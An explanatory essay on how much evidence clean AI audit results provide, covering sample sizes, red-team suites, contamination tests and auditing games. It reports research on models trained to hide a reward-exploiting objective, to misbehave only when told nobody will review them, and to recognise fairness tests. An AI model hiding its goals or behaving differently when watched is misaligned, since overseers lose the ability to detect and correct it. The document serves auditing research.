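Some people who find a flaw don't report it. A trader with a profitable strategy keeps it secret, and a bookmaker may restrict the account of a bettor whose success becomes obvious. Someone who discovers how to make a hiring model favour their application, or a chatbot give forbidden advice, may also prefer using the trick to reporting it. Trading on a secret strategy still tends to correct the price, but secretly exploiting a model's flaw doesn't fix it.

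If a flaw is worth V to someone who keeps it secret, a purely selfish finder will report it only if R is greater than V. A bounty therefore has to pay for reporting as well as searching. The most dangerous flaws may be worth the most to criminals, so a lack of reports is weakest as evidence that those flaws don't exist. But many finders aren't selfish. According to the forum post, people already look for vulnerabilities and post them on social media for fun.

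Contracts can also keep findings from the public. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and according to the forum post, Anthropic requires one too. There are good reasons not to publish a working method for extracting advice on biological weapons, and the developer still learns of the flaw and can fix it. But the public can't conclude from a lack of published findings that participants found nothing. By contrast, Twitter's bias bounty let participants publish their findings after a delay.

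Access rules limit who can search. OpenAI and Anthropic select participants for their biology programmes, and the forum post says both look for relevant experience. Selecting for experience probably raises the average hit rate, but it excludes people who might have tried something unusual.

The updating rule can account for unreported findings by multiplying the power of the search by the chance that a finder would report the flaw. Suppose auditors have an 80% chance of finding a flaw, raise no false alarms and publish only half of what they find. The public then has a 40% chance of hearing about a real flaw. If nobody reports one, a reader who thought the flaw 20% likely should now think it about 13% likely, compared with about 5% if auditors published everything.

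## How many tests must an AI model pass before a clean result counts?

An auditor of an AI model can usually create as many test cases as they can pay for, whereas researchers who study fund managers or betting lines have to wait for another year of returns or season of games. The number of cases an auditor needs depends mainly on whether they are looking for a small average gap between groups or a rare failure.

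### Small gaps between groups

Suppose a hiring model recommends 50% of men and 48% of women. An auditor who compares separate samples of men and women, using a two-sided 5% test, has an 80% chance of detecting the gap if each group contains

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. That comes to about 9,800 men and 9,800 women. A gap large enough to reach the four-fifths threshold can be much easier to find, since telling 50% from 40% takes about 385 people per group. But if the model recommends only 5% of men and 4% of women, the impact ratio is again 0.8 and the auditor needs about 6,700 per group.

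Most of this sample is needed to average out differences between applicants. An auditor who can write the inputs can avoid this by submitting each application twice, changing only the name. Pairs that get the same decision both times don't favour either sex, so the auditor compares the number of decisions that flip in each direction (McNemar's test). If the change of name counts against women in 4% of pairs and against men in 2%, the gap is still 2 points, but about 1,200 pairs are enough, which means 2,400 decisions instead of 19,600. But this method measures only the effect of the name. A model that penalises career breaks may reject more women, and swapping names would not reveal it.

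Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of search. A language model generated attributes that might affect a decision, and the researchers tested each on 766 to 2,500 pairs. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In hiring, the significant gaps that did not appear in the models' reasoning ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and almost all favoured women or Black applicants.

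Testing many attributes requires a stricter threshold, as it did for the 628 betting strategies. If an auditor tests 50 attributes with a Bonferroni correction, each attribute needs about 2,560 pairs instead of the 1,200 in the example above. Arcuschin and colleagues saved roughly a third of their queries by stopping early when the evidence was already strong or when an attribute had almost no chance of reaching significance. In their results table, "n.s." marks both attributes that showed no significant effect on a model and attributes they didn't test on it, so it doesn't always indicate a null result.

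Tests on small sets of paired requests have very little power to detect bias. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, includes a test of whether a model refuses one version of a request more often than the other. If only 9 pairs produce different responses, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only when at least 91% of the differences go the same way. Detecting a 3-to-1 imbalance takes about 30 such pairs, and a set of 50 contains that many only if at least 60% of its pairs produce different responses. The protocol requires auditors to report any result from fewer than 25 pairs as "insufficient sample".

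Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how to report a null result properly, by working out which effects it excludes. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the applicant's name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models ranked one group 0.067 positions lower. With extra data, an equivalence test ruled out a hiring penalty larger than 0.052 positions. The limits for lending and triage were higher, at 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could still exist there.

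They also checked their method by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. It estimated a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. For effects as small as the one in dispute, the equivalence test is therefore better evidence than this check.

### Using earlier answers to choose the next query

An auditor can also use fewer queries by choosing the most informative cases. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which here is the chance that the model gives a higher score for, for example, "surgeon" to a random surgeon than to a random person in another job. They wanted to estimate the difference between the AUC for men and for women.

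The researchers started with a small sample of GPT-4.1-mini's scores for biographies. They trained two small language models to reproduce those scores, one with the largest gender gap that fitted the data and the other with the smallest. They then queried GPT-4.1-mini about the biographies on which the two small models disagreed most, and repeated the process. Each round narrowed the range of possible gaps.

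Averaged over 20 runs, the error in the estimated gap fell below 0.02 after about 340 queries. Stratified sampling, which draws cases at random from each group, took 1,748, with a wide 95% interval of 564 to 3,060. In a second task, with a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, the figures were 144 queries and 5,956 with stratified sampling. The advantage shrinks when less precision is needed. For an error of 0.05, the biography task took 148 queries, compared with 212 for stratified sampling.

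These aren't sample sizes for 80% power. The true gender gaps in the biography task were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with a typical error of 0.02 could easily miss the smaller ones. An auditor doing a single audit can't measure the error in their estimate and has to rely on the range between the two small models. For GPT-4.1-mini, this range contained the true gap less often than in the hate-speech task because the small models were a poor match for that model. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range as a rough guide in such cases. The method also requires the auditor to know everyone's sex and occupation, and the repeated training takes a lot of computing.

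### Rare failures

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the calculation behind the rule of three to judge public safety test suites. If each harmful prompt is an independent test, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.95% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of passing 299 prompts, the fewest that keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995. AdvBench, a widely used suite, has 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all of them 59% of the time.

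| True failure rate | Clean prompts needed to keep false all-clears below 5% | Chance of passing all 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold, compared with a model half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% | 46,049 |

The last column is for a buyer who knows that no model is perfect and wants to tell a bad one from one that fails half as often. Passing 299 prompts divides the odds that a model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by only 4.5, because the better model would also usually fail at least once. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a buyer who thought the worse rate 20% likely should still think it 16% likely after a clean run on AdvBench.

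Kaur examined eight suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven have enough prompts that a model with a 1% failure rate would pass every test less than 5% of the time, but none has enough to do the same for a failure rate of 0.1%. Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts. A one-sided test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to detect a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, and AdvBench has only 23% power to detect that drop.

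Very rare failures require impractically large test suites. Suppose an auditor can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and wants to know whether a model fails at a given rate or half as often. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even a run with no failures reduces the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by less than half. The auditor could instead count borderline answers as failures too, since more common events take fewer prompts to detect. A clean result would then be stronger evidence, but about a broader kind of failure than the one the auditor set out to find.

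Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. When a 520-prompt test is meant to distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.5% of the time, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favour the better model, since it would average about 2.6 failures and the worse one about five.

### What counts as one test

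The table assumes that every prompt is an independent test, but people often build suites from a few templates and reword them. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the second prompt adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts estimate an average failure rate about as precisely as 153 independent prompts would.

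For a run with no failures, Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies between families. With the same family size and correlation, an AI model that fails 1% of the time would then pass all 520 prompts about 8% of the time, instead of 0.5%. In the extreme case where all the prompts in a family pass or fail together, the suite amounts to 21 tests, and the same AI model would pass them all 81% of the time.

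By running the same prompt many times, evaluators can learn how consistently a model handles it, but they learn little about other prompts. Repetition matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on one run may get a dangerous one on the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each of a set of prompts 100 times. About 5.5% of responses failed at the least random setting and 7.6% at the most random. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass three attempts in a row 86% of the time, so a benchmark that tries each prompt once or three times will miss many intermittent failures.

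Reports don't always make clear which of these an auditor counted. For its older model Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. As Kaur points out, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a bad response, but not the share of responses that are bad, which is what matters to users.

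When an expert attacker sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the attempts depend on each other. One campaign can still be very informative. Suppose it would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. By the updating rule, if it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If dangerous models failed 0.1% of fixed prompts and acceptable models failed 0.05%, a model would have to pass about 4,400 of them to provide the same evidence.

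Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5, so interpreting a null result also requires the attacker's success rate against acceptable models. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring the first requires models known to be dangerous. To add a second trial, the auditor has to restart the campaign with a different attacker who hasn't seen the first attacker's results.

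### From test inputs to real use

Passing every test in a suite supports an upper limit on a model's failure rate only for inputs like those in the suite. Suppose 2% of real conversations are in a language that the auditor didn't test, and the model fails in all of them. Its failure rate in use is at least 2%, but passing a million tests in English would not reveal this.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. By two measures of text similarity, the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This difference matters less for deliberate misuse, because the suites are meant to imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary use. Nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check how well the suites imitate them.

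Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. In one part of their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applicants who were identical except for names suggesting different races. The models tied all four every time, but they also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and when the researchers later asked what such requests were for, the models usually said they were tests of fairness or bias. These rankings alone could not have revealed a racial preference. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on applicants of varying quality, for which only 2% of the models' open-ended replies mentioned such a test.

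Auditors who examine a model's internal activity can run into a similar problem. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a model to predict something about the text the model is reading, such as whether it concerns a man or a woman. Researchers usually evaluate probes on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", in which every sentence contains a demographic marker. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) found that probes on six models had an AUC of about 1.0 on such pairs, but between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of the sentences contained a marker. An AUC of 0.5 is pure guessing.

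They also derived the smallest share of marked texts at which a probe can detect anything. For weak signals it is approximately

α\* ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

where s measures how far apart the two groups are inside the model, n is the number of texts, and z₁ + z₂ is Bloom's multiplier (2.49 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power). Once the groups are far apart, as they were in nearly all the models' results, increasing s no longer helps and only the number of texts matters. With 300 texts, about 5% to 6% must contain a marker for even a 50% chance of detection, and by the same method 80% power takes about 9%. This is for the best possible probe. In simulations, actual probes needed about twice the theoretical share or slightly more.

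Hai and Li recommend that auditors whose testing falls below the threshold report a clean result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". A probe that finds a representation of gender in a model doesn't show that the model treats anyone unfairly, because models have to represent gender to use pronouns correctly.

### Searching for leaked test questions

Benchmark scores can be biased too. If a model saw the test questions during training, its score will probably overstate its ability, a problem known as contamination. Two studies in 2026 searched for contamination and measured how much of it their own methods would miss.

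In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) wrote two new versions of each public test question, with the same facts and answer. A model that does better on the original wording may have seen it before. They tested five open models on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, and found no clear advantage on the originals.

To measure the tests' power, they repeatedly resampled these results and added an artificial advantage by marking some original questions as correct and their rewrites as wrong. The basic test checks only for a gap between the originals and the rewrites. But a rewrite might be harder to understand, so before claiming contamination they also required the gap to exceed the one found on private questions that no model could have seen. The table shows how often each test detected the added advantage in audits of 200 questions.

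| Planted advantage | Basic test, GSM8K | Basic test, ARC | Strict rule, GSM8K | Strict rule, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 56% | 84% | 0% | 2% |
| 10 points | 95% | 100% | 5% | 11% |
| 20 points | 100% | 100% | 58% | 64% |

The strict rule almost never raises a false alarm, but its null results are weak evidence. On GSM8K, a null result should lower a 50% belief in a ten-point advantage only to about 49%, partly because the private sets had just 60 and 40 questions. With 800 public and 200 private maths questions, the strict rule would detect a ten-point advantage 58% of the time. Even with the basic test, small audits reveal little. The researchers use a more cautious calculation below 200 questions, and with 100 questions it never detected an advantage of ten points or less.

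A more serious problem, which more questions would not fix, is that the audit misses any improvement that carries over from the original questions to the rewrites. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 of the GSM8K questions and measured how much their accuracy improved relative to questions they hadn't trained on. It rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. The audit measures only the 6-point difference, so it missed an estimated 76% of the improvement (95% interval 50% to 113%). If that estimate applied elsewhere, a ten-point gap between originals and rewrites would imply a total improvement of about 40 points, so the basic test's 95% power is for detecting very heavy contamination.

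Training one model on leaked ARC questions raised its accuracy by 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewrites. The rewrites kept the answer options word for word, so a model that had memorised the right option did equally well on both. The audit can't detect this kind of memorisation, however many questions of the same kind it includes.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, asked what share of a benchmark must have leaked before an auditor can tell. Their auditor gives each question a score, such as how predictable the model finds its wording, and compares the average with that of questions the model has not seen. If e is the difference between seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations, the smallest share detectable with 80% power among m questions is

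α ≈ 2.49 / (e√m)

This is Bloom's formula again, with the effect diluted by the questions that didn't leak. An auditor with 620 questions can detect a leak of 10% if the model scores one standard deviation higher on questions it has seen, but only a leak of at least 50% if it scores a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The formula assumes that the auditor already knows the model's average on unseen questions, and estimating that average from a sample raises the threshold.

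When Shihab and colleagues used this relationship to choose sample sizes, the sizes were too small in all nine valid test cases, each of which paired a small open model with a source of text. The samples should have given 80% power, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. Reaching 80% typically required about 1.7 times as many items. The shortfall probably arose because the formula relies on an approximation that works badly in small samples and because the actual test was more cautious than the formula assumed, but the researchers did not separate the two effects.

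Simulating the exact test on calibration data before choosing a sample size worked better. In eight of the nine cases, this gave power between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth, simulated power never reached 80%, so the method produced no sample size. The formula had given a sample size of 22 items for that case, which resulted in 1% power.

Both approaches need texts known to be in the model's training data and similar texts that are not. Outside auditors of a closed model usually have neither, so they can't calculate how large a leak their search would have missed.

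## How often do AI auditors miss flaws known to be present?

An auditor can calculate the statistical power of a fixed test, such as comparing a model's decisions on 1,200 pairs of job applications that differ only in the name. But many audits have no fixed test, and the auditor instead questions the model, follows up on anything odd and decides along the way what to look at next. The chance of finding a flaw then can't be calculated from a sample-size formula, because it depends mostly on whether the auditor thinks of the right question.

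Researchers can measure auditors' skill at finding flaws by deliberately training a flaw into a model, then asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The share who succeed is an estimate of the auditors' power to detect flaws of that kind. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a flaw in a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When developers train a chatbot, they often use a second model, the reward model, to score its answers in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They added documents describing these mistakes to Haiku's training data, then trained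 it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even when that made its answers worse. It generally didn't reveal this objective when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the objective. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the reward models' supposed mistakes and list more than 90% of those mistakes. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew of these mistakes. The rest of the task was easy after that.

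| Team | Access | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 11 | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Same, but one interpretability tool forbidden | 6 | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Messages to the model only (API) | 14+ | 70+ | Failed |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the training data. Team 1's researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can label. Team 3 wasn't allowed to use this tool. The researcher checked which features became active when the model processed a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and one of them led to the documents. The phrase came from the game's instructions, a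 hint that a real auditor wouldn't have.

In 70 hours of work, Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. The model would describe all 52 mistakes to anyone who asked about the "Oxford study" that supposedly discovered them, but Team 4 never asked about it. Team 3 had got the model to mention the study by writing the start of its answers, with words like "I should remember not to mention".

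Which team failed is only weak evidence that access made the difference. If access didn't matter and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API-only team. The hours are better evidence. The other teams took 42.5 researcher-hours for three finds, or about 14 hours each, and at that rate a team would have less than a 1% chance of finding nothing in 70 hours. But team 4's members also came from outside Anthropic, so we can't tell from this game whether the difference was due to their skill or their access. A later section covers how well extra data and computing can make up for limited access.

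The game had only one model, and its instructions told the teams that they would have to explain a potentially concerning behaviour, so no team could conclude that the model was sound. The game therefore gives some idea of how often auditors miss a flaw, but not of how often they would report one that isn't there.

### Thousands of audits by an AI agent

Human teams are expensive, and they can audit a given model only once because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked.

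The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (very roughly 19,000 words), then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten correct. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools, one of which was ordinary chat alone, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

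| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus batches of text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat plus batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat plus batches of answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat plus reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat plus "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

With the best tool, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied openings, and the audited model continues each as plain text rather than replying as an assistant. When the auditing agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their blog summary that agents often try even a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation.

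Some tools made the agent perform worse by giving it false leads. Honesty steering adjusts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, but the adjusted models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents that could only chat with it. Half of these report-reading agents used their questions to test ideas from the reports that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours, such as whether the model would try to preserve itself.

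The agent could also miss the flaw even when it had the evidence. Petri's reports on one model described how it grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents mistook this for flattery.

The 58.0% is an average over models that were not equally hard to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours by training models on documents that described them, and others by training on example conversations. On the easiest quarter of models to audit, all trained on documents, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On the hardest quarter, all trained on conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a newly released model would resemble.

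### Ten guesses and no sound models

In AuditBench, an agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses names the right behaviour. This is generous in one way, since anyone with the list of 14 behaviours could score 71% without talking to the model. But the agent had to come up with its own hypotheses, which is much harder. A buyer or regulator usually wants to know whether the model has any serious flaw at all, which is a different question.

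An auditor could correctly conclude that a model is biased and still fail AuditBench. *Distill to Detect* (2026) also uses the AuditBench agent, to look for hidden preferences such as a liking for owls. It counts a vague report such as "the model seems biased" as a failure, although many buyers would pay for that warning.

The AuditBench success rates can't show how often the agent would accuse a sound model, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent also never reports a null result, because it always submits ten guesses. The updating rule needs the rates at which an auditor flags both flawed and sound models. Under the optimistic assumption that an auditor flags 35.5% of flawed models and only 5% of sound ones, a null result would lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to 40%. If the auditor flagged 58.0% of flawed models instead, the probability would fall to 31%.

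Adding models without flaws to the benchmark would be difficult because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the odd habits that Llama already had. An agent that reports a flaw they didn't plant may therefore be right.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did include controls in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five small models to misbehave only when told that nobody will review their answers. One, for example, then stops warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a twin that always behaves well. The researchers tried ten standard methods of extracting hidden behaviour, collecting 100 responses per method from each model. Bad responses were about as common from the twins as from the flawed models. By the updating rule, a null result from any of these methods would be no evidence that a model lacks the flaw. Without the twins,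 a researcher could have counted the flawed models' bad responses as successful detections.

### Five failed audits of the same model

With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

Suppose a model has one of these two flaws, each equally likely, and the agent audits it five times without success. The average success rate for the two is about 60%. Someone who applied that rate to both flaws would expect five failures in a row 0.4⁵, or 1.0%, of the time. But the agent misses the animal-welfare flaw 6% of the time and the agreeing flaw 73% of the time, so the right calculation is

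(0.0625⁵ + 0.734⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.107

or 10.7%. Almost all of that comes from the harder flaw. If a buyer began with a 50% belief that the model had one of the two flaws, and the agent raised no false alarms, five failures should lower that belief to about 10%. Using the average would wrongly lower it to 1%.

A sixth audit is also less informative than the first. If the model is flawed and five audits have missed the flaw, it is almost certainly the one that is hard to find, so the sixth audit has a 27% chance of finding it, compared with 60% for the first.

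The same thing happens whenever flaws differ in difficulty. If q is the chance of finding a flaw in one run, then

average of (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ (1 − average q)ⁿ

and the two sides are equal only for a single run or when every flaw is equally hard. As n grows, the left side becomes an ever larger multiple of the right. For these two flaws it is 1.7 times as large after two runs and about 11 times after five. Even 10.7% is probably too low, because each of the two success rates pools four versions of the model, and some versions are likely to be harder than others.

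Auditors can miss fewer flaws by changing their method between runs, even if the second method is worse on average. Petri's reports lowered the agent's overall success rate, but its successes on the agreeing flaw rose from 17 to 41 runs out of 64, while those on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. If the two flaws are equally likely and the runs are independent, two audits with chat alone both miss the flaw 27% of the time, compared with 15% for one audit with chat alone and one with Petri's reports.

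For some flaws, changing the method helps far more than repeating it. One model was trained to express scepticism when discussing specific laws to regulate AI. Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. When it could also see batches of answers with the opening words supplied, it succeeded in 15 of 16. At those rates, it would need about 43 runs with ordinary chat to match the chance of success of one run with the added tool. The real number could be much lower or higher, because the rate for ordinary chat is based on a single success.

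### Newer auditors

AuditBench's success rates are for one small model on a limited budget, and stronger agents may do better. More recent measurements with other auditors still show large differences in success rates between flaws.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in a model that answers medical questions. Some versions favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. An agent running on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, then audited 163 of these versions. It was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias. An auditor's record of finding racial bias is therefore a poor guide to whether it would find age bias, even in the same kind of model.

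The agent did better on models that more often mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). This is worrying for hiring audits, because the gaps that Arcuschin and colleagues reported in hiring models didn't appear in those models' reasoning. The task was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because Wang and colleagues gave the agent ten of the model's answers to cases where the bias applied at the start. An ordinary auditor would have to find such cases first.

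Stronger models can all miss the same error. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested whether AI models could find known errors in BIXBench, a set of test questions for AI agents. Gemini 3.0 Flash identified 45.8% of the errors from the questions alone, and 66.7% when it also had summaries of agents' attempts to answer them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the summaries than without them. Every model tested missed one error, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", both with and without the summaries, so a second check by another company's model from the test would not have caught it.

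Kane and colleagues propose testing a model by retraining it. The auditor writes blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, letting only a small share of the adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. When 5% of the parameters could change, the test distinguished all five flawed models from their well-behaved twins, which the standard methods had failed to do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, even though the training examples were only loosely related to the planted behaviours.

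An auditor using this test doesn't have to guess what triggers a flaw, but must still suspect the flaw before writing the examples. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit. They also chose AuditBench models that showed their planted behaviour clearly, so the result may not hold for subtler behaviour.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The flaws in a commercial model arise from ordinary training rather than being planted, so an auditor's success at finding planted flaws may be a poor guide to how well it would find natural ones.

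The auditing game was probably too easy in one respect. Marks and colleagues point out that a few documents stated the model's secret outright, so teams with the training data had something definite to find, whereas a natural flaw might come from thousands of texts that each contribute a little. The game was probably also too hard, because they had deliberately trained the model to hide its objective, which may be unrealistic too.

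In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and planted each quirk in seven different ways. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed a quirk about equally often, but tools that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others.

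In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into part of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, which often made it harder to find. Quirks that models learned by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder still to find. If natural flaws resemble these cases, many published tests overstate how well such tools work. The experiment provides weaker evidence about auditors who just talk to a model, because the researchers deliberately excluded models whose quirks were easy to spot that way.

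Wang and colleagues found that planting a flaw can damage the rest of a model, making it worse at conversation or general knowledge. When they retrained 80 damaged models more carefully, one tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models that had recovered the most ability. It also did better on the more capable of 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' project. Among the medical models with a gender bias, however, a similar tool detected less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. A more realistic planted flaw can therefore be easier or harder to find, and no simple correction turns a success rate on planted flaws into one for natural flaws.

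Researchers can avoid the problem by using known natural flaws. Kane and colleagues tried their retraining test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Their own test prompts didn't elicit this behaviour, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search for prompts. Retraining 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much of the behaviour as retraining all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the other researchers had looked for in the same search and not found. This is encouraging, but known natural flaws are probably easier to detect than unknown ones.

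Planted flaws have a similar bias, because researchers can plant only what they have thought of. If auditors share the researchers' training and worries, they will do well on the test but may still miss flaws that neither group would imagine. Failures on planted flaws are therefore more informative than successes. An auditor who misses a flaw that appears in most conversations will probably miss a subtler natural one, while one who finds it may just have noticed a trace left by the planting.

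### A second look in New York

Another way to estimate how much an auditor misses is to have someone else check the same cases. New York State's comptroller did this for Local Law 144, the New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring tools like pymetrics's. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller found at least 17 potential ones in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

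These 17 are possible breaches of the law's requirements, and one company could account for several. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they concern matters such as the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence and whether the company posted the results properly. They don't show that any hiring model was biased. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city's reviewers caught about 6% of them. If a search with that detection rate and no false alarms found nothing, the probability of a breach would fall only from 50% to 48%.

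The comptroller's list may include false alarms, though, and may omit real breaches. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to investigate all the potential breaches.

A lack of resources doesn't seem to fully explain the reviewers' failure. DLA Piper says the department had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and didn't consult the city's technology office. The department relied mainly on complaints to find other breaches, and it received very few. But when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. If real complaints failed to get through at a similar rate, the small number received was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

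The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including more thorough reviews of bias audits, but declined to study why it received so few complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained funding, staff and a commissioner who takes a more aggressive approach to enforcement. Testing its reviewers on bias audits with known defects would show whether reviews that find no problems now deserve more weight.

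## Why do some flaws survive long and expert searches?

A flaw can survive years of expert searching if the experts all search in much the same way. Auditors who share training, tools and assumptions may all miss the same class of flaws, whatever their budget. This is the extreme case of the uneven difficulty described in the last section, where an AI agent missed some planted flaws far more often than others.

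### The blind-spot floor

Suppose auditors of one kind can never find a share b of the flaws that a model might have, counting likelier flaws for more. Each auditor has a chance q of finding any other flaw. If the model has a flaw and n auditors search independently, the probability that they all find nothing is

P(N | F) = b + (1 − b)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as more auditors search, but the first doesn't change. The likelihood ratio of a null result therefore can't fall below b. (False alarms don't alter this, because auditors raise them equally often for a sound model and for one whose flaw they can't see.) If p is the probability of a flaw before the search, the lowest it can reach is

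bp / (bp + 1 − p)

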